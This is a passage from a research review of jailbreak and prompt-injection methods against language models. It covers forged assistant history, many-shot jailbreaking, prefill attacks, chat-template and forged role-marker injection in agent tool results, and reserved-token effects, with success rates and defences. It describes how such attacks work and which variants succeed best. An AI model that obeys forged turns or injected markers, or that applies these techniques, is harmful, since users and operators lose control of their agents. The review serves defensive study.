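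One version of the attack forges an earlier assistant turn that starts to answer the harmful request, then asks the model to continue. The other gives the model a preliminary task so that any harmful content comes later in its new reply. On the 520 requests, with LlamaGuard-2 as the judge, the forged beginning worked on 90.6% of attempts against Gemma-2-9B and on none against Llama-3.1-8B. The delayed answer worked on 28.7% of attempts against Gemma and 65.4% against Llama. Which version works better depends on the model, and an average over the ten models would hide this.

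The score also depends on the judge. With the same requests and method, the delayed-answer attack on GPT-4o scored 52.8% when judged by LlamaGuard-2 and 73.9% when judged by the stricter LlamaGuard-3. Meng and colleagues got their most prominent results, 89% on Llama-3.1-8B and 82% on GPT-4o, by allowing ten queries for each request and rewording the request after each failure.

Besides forged assistant replies, the histories included a false system message requiring the model to answer, two exchanges in which the assistant said it would never refuse, and a poor answer followed by the user's criticism and a demand to try again. Meng and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. The table gives the success rates for the forged-beginning attack.

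| History | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 57.1% | 90.6% |
| Without the false system message | 1.0% | 86.9% |
| Without the declarations that it would never refuse | 36.5% | 89.8% |
| Without the poor answer and criticism | 14.4% | 79.8% |

On Llama-3-8B, the attack almost stopped working without the false system message, so its 57.1% success rate was mostly due to forged authority. Gemma 2's template has no system role, so the researchers put that text in the user's message, and removing it made little difference.

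The declarations are the closest thing in these experiments to an explicit promise, so they should have a large effect if the consistency account is right. They added about 21 points on Llama-3-8B but less than one on Gemma-2-9B. In the delayed-answer attack, removing them changed the rate by at most about one point on each of the three models tested. This is only weak evidence against the consistency account, because the false system message imposed the same obligation and may have made the promise redundant. Testing the promise alone would require a history without that message.

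Meng and colleagues suspect that Meta patched the weakness that the forged beginning exploits before releasing Llama 3.1, because the attack's success rate fell from 57.1% on Llama-3-8B to zero on Llama-3.1-8B. However, their results for the 70-billion-parameter models complicate this explanation, since the rate rose from 1.0% to 21.7% between the same two releases.

### Editing replies the model really wrote

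An attacker can also keep a model's genuine answers but remove the parts that hinder the attack. *Multi-turn Jailbreaking via Global Refinement and Active Fabrication* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) combines this kind of editing, called active fabrication, with a series of questions that starts innocuously and gradually approaches a harmful goal. An attacking model plans the questions. After each answer, it removes safety warnings and rewrites the rest to read smoothly. If the target keeps refusing a question, it drops that exchange from the history.

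The method assumes that a refusal or warning in the history makes another refusal more likely, because a cautious reply follows naturally after the model has written, for example, that it wants to be responsible. The attacker therefore deletes these signs of caution instead of adding a forged agreement to help.

Tang and colleagues attacked six models on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Another language model graded the responses from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as success. The full method succeeded on 95% of requests to GPT-4o and 39.5% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an average of 82.1%. To measure the contribution of editing, they took 50 requests and ran the planned questions with and without it:

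| Model | Planned questions only | With edited history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78% | 82% |

With editing, the average rose from 58% to 64%. Each of the 50 requests accounts for two percentage points, so the gain on GPT-4o amounts to two requests and the loss on Claude 3.5 Haiku to one. Revising the remaining questions after every answer helped much more, raising the average to about 76% without any editing. The editing step deleted both refused exchanges and warnings, so the comparison doesn't show which deletion produced the gain.

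Counting refusal phrases can overstate how often an attack succeeds. Tang and colleagues ran Crescendo, an older attack that gradually steers a conversation towards a harmful request. It succeeded on 96.7% of attempts when success meant the absence of a refusal phrase, but on 8.9% when the graded response had to score 5. Many of its conversations had drifted to a safer subject, such as the penalties for a crime instead of instructions for committing it.

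Wei and colleagues relied mainly on refusal phrases but also had GPT-4 check a sample of responses for harmful content. The two measures differed by less than six points on average across their attacks, and by at most 15. Counting refusal phrases can therefore be a reasonable shortcut when the request is direct, but it can badly mislead when the conversation strays from the request.

### Hundreds of invented exchanges

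Many-shot jailbreaking uses a long series of forged replies instead of one. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used a model without safety training to write hundreds of harmful questions with compliant answers. They shuffled these pairs, called shots, formatted them as a dialogue between a user and the target model, added a final question and sent everything as a single query.

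"Many-shot Jailbreaking" reports tests on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all 2023 models. The tasks included harmful requests, yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, and ordinary questions that a jailbroken model answers with insults. The researchers used a refusal classifier to determine whether Claude 2.0 had complied with the harmful requests. Five shots, or invented exchanges, had no effect on these requests, while 256 worked consistently. The researchers extended the prompts to nearly 70,000 tokens without the rate of harmful responses leveling off. On the personality questions, about 128 shots were enough to elicit the malign answers from every model that could accept a prompt of that length.

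To compare models and training methods, Anil and colleagues measured the probability that a model assigned to a particular harmful response. This can reveal a change even when the model would almost never produce the response in practice. The results followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful response | n shots)] = C × n^(−α) + K

The left side is the average negative log-probability of the response, so a lower value means a more successful attack. C determines how high the curve starts, α determines how quickly it falls with each additional shot, and K is the level it approaches as the number of shots grows. If K is zero, the formula gives a straight line on a log-log plot, where C sets the line's height at one shot and α sets its slope.

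An invented example shows why the difference between C and α matters for safety. In it, "yes" is the harmful answer to a yes-or-no question, α = 0.5 and K = 0. Safety training doubles C from 8 to 16.

| Shots | Probability of "yes" before training | Probability of "yes" after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| 256 | 60.7% | 36.8% |
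| 1,024 | 77.9% | 60.7% |

After training, the attacker needs four times as many shots to reach any given probability, because multiplying C by a factor f multiplies the required number of shots by f^(1/α). Someone who tested with only one shot would conclude that training had solved the problem. If training had reduced α to zero, extra shots would not help the attacker.

Anil and colleagues found the first pattern when they tracked a model through ordinary safety training. Supervised training on good responses and reinforcement learning both raised the intercept, but neither reduced the exponent. Training on many-shot attacks didn't reduce it either. The curves that Arora and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1 show a similar pattern.

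A positive K limits compliance, as the forgery hypothesis did in the earlier calculation. With K = 0.69, for instance, the probability of "yes" in the table could never exceed about 50%. Anil and colleagues found no significant change in K during safety training, so the training they studied did not teach the model to discount a long record. A higher K would not by itself have shown that the model had learned to do this, because K could also rise for reasons unrelated to forgery.

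Other researchers have reproduced the general pattern. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same power law for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Compromesso! Italian Many-Shot Jailbreaks Undermine the Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) found that adding Italian examples generally produced more unsafe answers in every model tested, with clear diminishing returns.

#### What the shots teach

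Several of Anil and colleagues' results support in-context learning as the explanation. Performance on harmless tasks, including trivia and logic questions, followed power laws of the same form. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents, meaning they learned faster from the examples. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, describes the attack as a special case of in-context learning.

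The researchers kept the final questions about deception and varied the subjects of the invented exchanges that came before them. Examples only about discrimination had no effect, but a mix of examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception.

The discrimination examples had no effect, which is evidence against a simple version of character inference, in which the model infers a generally compliant assistant from any run of compliant answers. The success of the varied set is consistent with a more careful version, because compliance across many subjects is better evidence of a general disposition than compliance on one. It is equally consistent with in-context learning, since varied examples define a broader task. Both accounts are also consistent with the practical consequence that an attacker doesn't need to already have an example of the content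 they want.

### Writing the opening of the reply

In the classic prefill attack, the words that the attacker supplies for the start of the reply agree to the request. The attack exploits the fact that the probability of a whole reply is a product, with one factor for each token:

P(reply | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × P(x₃ | prompt, x₁, x₂) × …

Safety training can make a harmful reply unlikely by reducing only the probabilities of its first few tokens. Suppose a model starts a compliant reply to a forbidden request in 0.1% of attempts but, once it has started, completes the reply 90% of the time. Without a prefill, the attacker succeeds in 0.09% of attempts. A prefill supplies the start of the reply and raises the success rate to 90%. If training had also reduced the completion rate to 10%, the same prefill would succeed in 10% of attempts.

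Qi and colleagues, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), found that refusal training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. Meng and colleagues, who call this weakness shallow safety alignment, measured a related effect in Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-11B. When they inserted about 100 words of harmless text between the request and the opening of a compliant answer, the models assigned that opening a higher probability, even though the harmless text did not lead into it. The models were thus less resistant to the harmful words later in the reply, as one would expect if training had concentrated on its start.

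Prefills may work because a reply that opens with agreement usually continues with the answer, and training data rarely contain replies that agree and then refuse. This explanation does not require the model to believe anything about its past. The success of a forged earlier turn is harder to explain this way, because the model still writes the first token of its new reply, where refusal training has the most influence. The Context Compliance Attack works despite that, which suggests that the forged turn makes a compliant opening more likely.

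Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) found in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that prefilling remained a reliable attack on the latest open-weight models, although the technique had been public for years. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next Thinking had stronger safeguards than earlier generations but still produced harmful responses, particularly when the attacker tailored the prefill to the model. Developers can block prefills in an API, as Anthropic has done for its newer models, but they can't block them in a model that runs on the attacker's own machine.

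### Controls on who seems to be speaking

A forged reply may work through character inference or pattern-following, but it may also work simply because the surrounding text makes the request seem acceptable. Tang and colleagues' measurements of Llama 3.1's internal activations are consistent with this. As the conversation grew, the model's representation of a harmful question moved slightly closer to those of harmless questions, possibly because the context concealed the question's intent.

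In their main experiments, Microsoft, Meng and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues did not compare the same words in a genuine assistant turn and in the user's message. Wei and colleagues came closer. They presented the same invented exchange either with speaker labels that made it look like real history or in a prompt that openly described it as a conversation for the model to continue as role-play.

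| Model | Open role-play | Apparent history |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 53% | 73% |
| Vicuna-13b | 77% | 92% |
| ChatGLM2-6b | 39% | 91% |
| InternLM-7b | 82% | 73% |

On three of the four models, the exchange worked better as apparent history than as open role-play. Wei and colleagues conclude that a model is less alert when the source of the text is unclear, but the role-play prompt also contained an explicit instruction that the other version lacked. Both versions put the exchange inside the user's message, so the experiment measures the effect of the presentation and not of the assistant's slot. The rates for open role-play were also high, so a model can often comply even when the prompt gives every sign that the exchange is invented.

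In the stereotype test, Wei and colleagues also replaced the speaker labels with blank spaces and kept the forged agreements. Only Vicuna-13b still showed a notable effect, so the persuasive content of the agreements was not enough for the other models. This result counts against the idea that the models merely absorbed an opinion from the context, but it does not favour belief over pattern-following, because removing the labels also makes questions harder to distinguish from answers.

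Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels throughout their invented dialogues, so that the user label introduced the bad answers. They tested this on the task in which the model learns to insult people. The swap changed the intercept of the power law but barely changed its slope, and if anything it made the attack more effective. They got similar results with translated labels and with "Question" and "Answer".

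This result seems to support the view that the model learns from a pattern regardless of who produced it, but it doesn't rule out that the model tracks the speaker. A consistent swap also puts the final answer under the user label, so the same speaker gives the earlier answers and the final one. The model could infer that speaker's character from the earlier answers, whatever the label. Anil and colleagues also found that the internal representations of unfamiliar labels came to resemble those of the real user and assistant labels as the examples accumulated, so the model may have learned which label stood for the assistant. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to leave the bad answers with one speaker and ask the other for the next reply.

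Even a well-controlled comparison of message slots would not show that a model believes it wrote the forged text. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 harmless choices, such as independent or blockbuster video games, and prefilled its reply with about 25 words favouring the option it normally rejects. They then asked it whether anyone had inserted text into its replies. In 28% of trials, the model followed the insertion but identified it when asked. When the forgery was instead a complete turn earlier in the conversation, the model did both in only 4% of trials, and in 28% it returned to its usual choice without identifying the forgery. A model can therefore follow inserted text that it identifies when asked afterwards, though it may not have recognised the insertion while writing.

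## Attack experiments with forged role markers

In the experiments with invented replies, the attacker mainly tried to make the model treat those replies as the assistant's own. Other attacks tamper with the role markers. An attacker can omit them, replace them with another model's, or type imitations into text that the model should treat as data. Researchers have measured these attacks since 2024, and in 2026 they began to separate the effect of a marker's characters from the effect of the reserved token that normally represents it.

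### A format that only the model has to follow

Developers train a chat model to refuse harmful requests in conversations that follow its template. *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that users don't have to follow that template. Someone who controls the whole token sequence can send a harmful request in another format, which the model may refuse less reliably.

They write a normal prompt as:

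x = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

The symbol ⊕ joins pieces of text. The markers b and e open and close a turn, r₁ names the user, m is the user's message, and r₂ names the assistant. A format mismatch attack keeps m and changes or removes the rest. A message overflow attack keeps the format but adds text after r₂, where the model's reply belongs, so it is the same thing as a response prefill.

Jiang and colleagues tested eight models on 520 harmful requests. The table shows the attack success rates, as judged by LlamaGuard-2. The prefill is the same short agreeing phrase for every request.

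| Model | Normal format | All markers removed | Agreeing prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 89.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 83.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 12.7% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 84.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | 51.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.1% | not tested | 83.5% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0% | not tested | 8.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | not tested | 24.2% |

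The researchers could not remove the markers from Gemini or Claude prompts because those APIs did not let users change the template. They reached GPT-3.5 through Microsoft's Azure service, which at the time let customers write the entire prompt. OpenAI's own API allowed neither attack.

Without its markers, Llama-3-8B went from refusing nearly every request to answering half of them. A plausible reason is that a model without the chat format continues the text as a base model does, and its refusal training only covered replies to a user. Jiang and colleagues suggest more generally that the model interprets the request differently, but they did not test why. The success rate also depends on how replies are judged. When Jiang and colleagues counted every reply without a refusal phrase, Vicuna's rate without markers was 90.6% instead of 40.4%, so many of its replies were neither refusals nor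 harmful answers.

On some models, replacing the markers had much less effect than removing them. When Jiang and colleagues put the requests in ChatML, OpenAI's format, the success rate was 0.2% on Llama-3-8B and 3.3% on Llama-2-7B. Neither model has reserved tokens for ChatML's markers, so their tokenizers split the markers into several ordinary tokens. The models evidently still recognised a chat format from the characters and refused as usual. The success rate with ChatML was higher on Vicuna, at 37.9%, and GPT-3.5 answered 77.7% of the requests in Vicuna's simple template.

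### The cost of training against template attacks

Jiang and colleagues then tried to fine-tune Vicuna to resist both attacks. They applied the attacks to 60% of the harmful requests, paired each one with a refusal, and trained the model on these pairs. After 20 passes through the data, each attack they tried on the remaining requests succeeded at most 6.4% of the time, as measured with LlamaGuard-2.

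The training also made the model less helpful. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation and instruction following, fell from 6.28 to 6.02. Jiang and colleagues consider this a significant loss, comparable to a drop from about the level of Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model to below the 7-billion-parameter version. Stopping after five passes gave a score of 6.15, but the agreeing prefill still worked on 23.1% of requests.

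They conclude that developers have to balance safety against helpfulness, but their additional runs, which mixed in harmless requests, make that conclusion less certain. After five passes on one mix, the model's helpfulness score was 6.36, higher than before any safety training, and the success rate of the agreeing prefill had fallen from 89.4% to 17.3%. After 20 passes, the score had dropped to 5.26 and the prefill's success rate had risen to 50.6%. More training made the model both less helpful and easier to attack, whereas a trade-off would have improved one while worsening the other. The loss of helpfulness may have come from an unstable training recipe on one small model.

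### Imitation markers in tool results

The attacker in the ChatBug experiments is the user. AI agents also read text from strangers, such as web pages and emails, and *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) tested what happens when that text contains forged role markers.

In a harmless version, a user asks an agent for tomorrow's weather. The weather page contains a forged marker that ends the tool result, a forged marker that starts a user's turn, and then the words "Answer in French". If the agent answers in French, it has followed the page's text as if the user had written it. The attacker does not need to know what the user asked.

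Chang and colleagues tested the same malicious instruction with and without imitation role markers. Both versions began with a command to ignore earlier instructions. In the version with markers, this command appeared to come from the system and the malicious instruction from the user. They ran the comparison on AgentDojo, where agents carry out complete tasks, and on InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark. In InjecAgent, the agent reads one poisoned tool result, and the researchers check whether it uses the tool the attacker named.

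Chang and colleagues also put an entire forged conversation history into the tool result, because an attacker who plants text on a web page cannot hold a conversation with the agent. For each instruction, they had GPT-4.1 write a seven-turn dialogue in which the user gives innocent-sounding reasons for the request and the assistant agrees to carry it out. The table shows success rates averaged over six open-weight models. Some of these averages were calculated for this report from the results for each model.

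| Benchmark and content | Plain text | Imitation markers |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, direct instruction | 5.2% | 32.1% |
| AgentDojo, invented dialogue | 20.0% | 39.0% |
| InjecAgent, direct instruction | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| InjecAgent, invented dialogue | 7.7% | 52.3% |

On AgentDojo, forged role markers raised the success rate of the direct instruction from 5.18% to 32.05%. Every model followed the instruction more often with the markers, though for Grok-2 on InjecAgent the increase was only about one percentage point. Chang and colleagues attribute this to Grok-2's template, which separates roles with little more than a divider.

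With markers, the dialogue raised the success rate by six or seven points on average. But on AgentDojo, Kimi K2 followed the instruction 29.3% of the time when it was given directly and 13.9% of the time when it came in a dialogue. The dialogues combined several kinds of persuasion, including an invented system message presenting the attacker's instruction as authorised by the user. Chang and colleagues did not test the assistant's apparent agreement separately, so the gain could have come from that agreement or from the rest of the dialogue. Changing the number of turns made little difference to the success rate.

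Some models responded only to their own markers. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 followed 57.2% of instructions wrapped in its own template and at most 0.3% of those wrapped in any of six other templates. Kimi K2 also responded to another model's markers, following 53.7% of instructions in Qwen3's template, compared with 67.3% in its own.

Chang and colleagues also replaced the markers' characters with near-identical ones from other alphabets. The attack success rate on Qwen3 in AgentDojo fell from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same rate as for plain text. The substitution changes both the characters the model receives and the tokens that represent them, so the result does not show which change caused the drop.

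The main results have the same ambiguity because Chang and colleagues used the models through a hosted service and could not see how its servers tokenized the imitation markers. The success rates could reflect a flaw in the server software, role confusion in the model, or both.

### Identical text with different tokens

*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, September 2026) kept the visible text identical and changed only the tokens. Most earlier studies of template attacks had changed both together, including *Virtual Context* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which inserted special tokens to strengthen existing jailbreaks.

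The researchers ran open-weight models themselves and supplied the token IDs directly. In Qwen3, for example, a tokenizer can encode the twelve-character marker that opens a turn as one reserved token or as six subwords, the ordinary pieces it uses for any other text. Both decode to the same characters, so a log of the conversation would look identical.

According to Edelman and colleagues, modern tokenizers split imitation role markers into ordinary tokens, but not every server does this. Zhan and colleagues found that version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a program many organisations use to run open-weight models, turned imitation markers into reserved tokens in both user messages and tool results.

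The researchers compared four ways of presenting the same malicious instruction in a tool result:

| Condition | Role markers | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | Reserved tokens | Normal tokens |
| Split | Ordinary subwords | Normal tokens |
| Matched | Reserved tokens | Some words cut into extra pieces |
| Plaintext | None, only plain labels such as "System:" | Normal tokens |

Comparing Reserved with Split does not fully isolate the effect of the reserved tokens, because splitting the markers also makes the input 7 to 33 tokens longer, depending on the model. Other researchers have found that models can respond differently to the same text when it is split into tokens in an unusual way. For example, splitting "calendar" into "cal", "en" and "dar" gives the model three vectors instead of one, even though the text is the same.

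The Matched condition keeps the reserved tokens and makes cuts like these in ordinary words near the start of the tool result, until the input is exactly as long as in Split. This divides the total difference into two parts:

Reserved − Split = (Reserved − Matched) + (Matched − Split)

Reserved minus Matched measures how much the extra tokens weaken the attack. Matched minus Split, which Zhan and colleagues call the identity gap, measures how much the reserved tokens strengthen it. The control is conservative because it cuts words where the tokenizer never would, while Split uses the tokenizer's standard pieces. Any harm to the attack from these unusual cuts would make the identity gap look smaller than it is.

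### Results for Llama 3.1 and two other families

Zhan and colleagues used 400 InjecAgent cases in which the attacker wanted the agent to use a harmful tool, a category called direct harm. Another 400 involved stealing data. An attack succeeded if the model's next output called the attacker's tool. Because results varied slightly even with the model's randomness turned off, the researchers ran each test three to five times and accepted a gap only if it was statistically significant in every run. These are the success rates for direct harm:

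| Model | Reserved | Matched | Split | Plaintext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded in 98.2% of cases when the forged role markers were encoded as reserved tokens, and in 39.7% when the same characters were encoded as ordinary subwords. The extra tokens produced by the subword encoding account for 0.4 points of that drop (98.2% to 97.8%), and the loss of the reserved tokens accounts for the remaining 58.

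The Plaintext rate was 51.6%, so an attacker whose markers arrived as ordinary text succeeded less often than one who used no markers. In a related test, Llama's compliance fell as the imitation came closer to the real marker, from 52.0% with plain labels to 46.1% with an invented marker of similar shape and 40.2% with the real marker's characters as subwords. Zhan and colleagues do not explain this pattern, but it shows that Llama 3.1 does not simply obey anything that looks like a role marker.

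The Reserved condition reproduces a flaw in the server's software, while the Split condition tests whether the model confuses roles. The markers' characters gave the attacker no advantage over plain labels on Llama 3.1 and Seed-OSS, but they added about 11 points on GLM-4.5.

Across these three families and both kinds of attack, the identity gap ranged from 39 to 66 points. Zhan and colleagues also tested whether Split worked badly because it disturbed the text at the marker itself, while Matched disturbed text about 25 tokens earlier. When they moved the extra cuts to the words immediately before or after a marker, the gap barely changed in most cases. It stayed above 40 points even on Llama 3.1, where cuts after the marker had the most effect.

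The gaps were smaller on AgentDojo, where the agent has to complete the attacker's whole task. They were 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. The attack rarely succeeds there even with reserved tokens, which leaves less room for a drop. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the success rate against Llama 3.1 fell from 22.5% with reserved tokens to 6.7% with subwords, a drop of only 16 points but more than two-thirds of the successful attacks.

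### How reasoning helped the attacker on Qwen3

On Qwen3-8B, by contrast, the researchers found an identity gap of 8 points for direct harm and no reliable gap for data stealing. Most of the attack's effect came from the characters of the markers. With subwords alone, the attack succeeded 75.3% of the time, compared with 20.4% for plain labels. Capitalising one letter in each marker lowered the attack's success rate by 39 points on this model and by less than 10 on any other.

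Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed the reasoning, the success rate with reserved tokens rose slightly, while the rate with subwords fell from 75.3% to 35.8%. The identity gap grew from 8 points to 50. Suppressing the reasoning in Qwen3-32B roughly doubled the gap, from 18 points to 35.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that a reserved token makes the model act on the instruction directly, while ordinary characters require it to infer that a new turn has begun. Reasoning therefore helped the attacker. In arithmetic experiments by Sinha and colleagues, reasoning instead protected Qwen3 models from the influence of their earlier mistakes. Reasoning makes a model better at interpreting its input, but in Zhan's experiments the most natural interpretation of the characters, that a new turn had begun, was wrong.

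With subword markers, turning the reasoning off raised the share of outputs with no tool call from 25% to 64%. In many of the failed attacks, therefore, the agent did nothing instead of returning to the user's task. This is safer than obeying the attacker but of little use to the user.

### Replacing the marker's vector

A reserved token's number affects the model only through its learned vector. To find out which vectors carry the effect, Zhan and colleagues kept the Reserved input as it was and replaced only the vectors at the marker positions. They ran 510 direct-harm cases on two models:

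| Vector at each marker position | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own vector | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| A different reserved token's vector | 96.1% | 86.9% |
| The most similar ordinary token's vector | 98.4% | 78.2% |
| The average of the marker's subword vectors | 58.4% | 76.9% |
| Split input, for comparison | 39.8% | 78.2% |

On Llama 3.1, another reserved token, which normally introduces a call to a built-in tool, worked almost as well as the right one. This suggests that the model responds to a fairly general signal that the structure of the conversation is changing, and takes the details from the words that follow. An ordinary token with a similar vector restored the attack completely, so the token does not need to be reserved. Averaging the subword vectors recovered only about a third of what was lost with Split.

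The results for Qwen3-8B are harder to interpret because its own marker vector and the Split input differed by only six points. Both ordinary vectors gave about the same result as Split, and the other reserved token kept the full effect. This fits the idea that reserved vectors account for Qwen3's gap, but a gap this small cannot support much more. The researchers also changed these vectors inside the model, which nobody can do by sending text.

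### Where the reserved tokens get their authority

A reserved token's vector starts with no particular meaning and gains its influence through training. To find out which stage of training matters, Zhan and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They wrote the beginning of a tool call for each model and recorded the scores it gave to the attacker's tool and the user's tool as the next word. They did not count successful tool calls because base models do not reliably end their turns, which would have made the comparison unfair.

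These scores are logits, the raw values that a model converts into probabilities. If L is the logit for a tool's name, the measure is:

gap = (L_attacker − L_user) in Matched − (L_attacker − L_user) in Split

A positive gap means reserved markers shift the model towards the attacker's tool. A gap of g multiplies the odds in the attacker's favour by e^g.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
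| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

Instruction tuning made all three models more responsive to the reserved markers. The markers multiplied the attacker's odds of success by about 2,500 for the tuned Qwen3-1.7B and by about two for the tuned Qwen3-8B. None of the base models was clearly more responsive to reserved markers, and two tended to be less responsive to them.

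Zhan and colleagues' explanation is that reserved markers appear only at real turn boundaries in the later stages of training, so the model can learn to treat their vectors as reliable evidence of a new turn. The training-distribution account of forged replies is the same kind of argument, applied to the assistant's earlier turns. The comparison of base and tuned models is some direct evidence for the argument about markers, although instruction tuning also changes many other things about a model.

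The measure probably captures only part of the effect. The tuned Seed-OSS model had a gap of 0.33, which multiplies the odds by only 1.4, yet its attack success rate fell by 59 points when the markers lost their reserved tokens. The researchers had already started the tool call, so the measure could not show whether the model would have made one.

### Why an earlier study found no effect

Several months earlier, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had also tested Qwen3-8B in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*. When they split the model's role markers into single characters, the probability of the tool call they were measuring fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. They concluded that the attack depends on text that looks like a tag, not on special tokens.

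Deng and colleagues' measure was insensitive because they had selected cases in which the full attack worked and a plain instruction failed, and the starting probability was practically 100%. Near that limit, a large change in a model's preferences produces a tiny change in probability. Suppose the attacker's tool leads by 10 logits and the only alternative is the user's tool, so the attacker's tool has a probability of 99.995%. If the lead shrinks to 7 logits, the odds fall by a factor of 20, but the probability is still 99.91%.

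Zhan and colleagues reproduced the result by applying a similar measure to their own cases. Splitting the markers into characters lowered the average probability on Qwen3-8B only from 99.998% to 99.860%, but it cut the attack success rate by 54 points when the model wrote its own output. On Llama 3.1, where about half of the cases started below 99%, the effect did show in the probability measure, which fell from 95.5% to 55.7%.

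The replication may not match the original exactly, because Deng and colleagues describe their measure in one place as the probability of the token that opens a tool call and in another as the probability of the attacker's call. Zhan and colleagues used the second definition, supplying the opening of the call and measuring which tool the model would name. Under either definition, a starting value of 100.00% is a problem because it leaves no room for a visible drop.

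Part of Deng and colleagues' conclusion still holds for the model they studied. Removing the angle brackets from the markers reduced the probability to 0.05%, so the tag-like appearance of the text clearly mattered. Zhan and colleagues similarly found that Qwen3-8B, when allowed to reason, relies mostly on the characters of the markers. But this conclusion does not extend to Llama 3.1, GLM-4.5 or Seed-OSS, where most of the attack's success came from the reserved tokens.

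### Encoding untrusted markers as ordinary text

A server can put every conversation in the Split condition by encoding reserved strings in untrusted text as ordinary subwords. Unlike the adversarial training in the ChatBug study, this doesn't change the model. On 57 harmless AgentDojo tasks, agents completed 69.0% with this encoding and 64.9% without it. The difference was not significant, though the test could have missed a drop in the completion rate of up to about 14 points.

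The protection is incomplete, partly because the standard setting skips some tool markers in about half of the tokenizer configurations that Zhan and colleagues audited. An attacker can also regain much of the lost success by avoiding reserved tokens, with attack success rates of 70.4% to 92.2% across the four models even when the protection is on. Correcting the server's tokenization removes the easiest version of the attack, but the model still responds as it learned to when other text has a similar internal representation to the reserved tokens.

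The fixed-text experiments cover only open-weight models that the researchers could run themselves. Outsiders using a text-only API cannot choose whether to encode a role marker as a reserved token or as subwords, and some APIs reject reserved strings. The size of the effect in closed models is therefore unknown.

The imitation markers were also always inside tool results, and in most tests they introduced a false system message. Zhan and colleagues tried two variants with a forged assistant turn. In the first, the assistant turn reported that a tool call had succeeded, and a false user turn then gave the malicious instruction. In the second, a false system message gave the instruction and the assistant turn began to accept it. The identity gap on Llama 3.1 was 55 points for the first variant and 62 for the second, close to the original 58. On Qwen3-8B, the first variant succeeded about 94%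 of the time whether or not the markers were reserved tokens. This was higher than the original attack's success rate, but the forged assistant turn may not explain the increase, because the instruction had also moved from the system turn to the user turn.

Re-encoding imitation markers does nothing against a forged reply in the message list, where the markers are genuine.

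## Measurements of how models decide who is speaking

An attack's success rate does not show which speaker the model attributed the forged text to. An agent that obeys an instruction on a web page may have mistaken it for the user's request, or it may have recognised it as part of the page and obeyed anyway. Identifying speakers more accurately would correct only the first error.

In 2026, two groups of researchers looked for role confusion directly. Ye and colleagues measured it from models' internal activations. Edelman and colleagues compared how models treat real and false users, and also asked the models who had sent each message.

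### Role probes

As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. A role probe takes one such list, h, and estimates the probability that the token belongs to each role r:

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

The sum is over all roles. The probe learns only the weights w and constants b, so it can't detect anything more complicated than a weighted sum of the activations.

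A probe trained on ordinary conversations could identify roles correctly without detecting the role markers. Users tend to ask questions, tool results often look like code, and a model's reasoning reads like hurried notes, so the probe could learn these styles instead. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages that did not come from conversations and made five versions of each, using the markers for system, user, tool, assistant and reasoning. Recent templates mark reasoning separately from the assistant's answer.

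A passage about bridges has the same words in all five versions, so the probe cannot use style to tell them apart. It can use only the markers' effect on the activations of the words that follow. The researchers excluded the markers' own tokens and added filler text so that a passage's position would not reveal its role.

They then applied the probe to a conversation in which OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B helped a beginner grow tomatoes. With the correct markers, the probe assigned the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's answers. The figure for the reasoning was 83% with no markers and 85% with the whole conversation inside user markers. In the latter case, the probe assigned the reasoning only a 2% probability of being the user's text.

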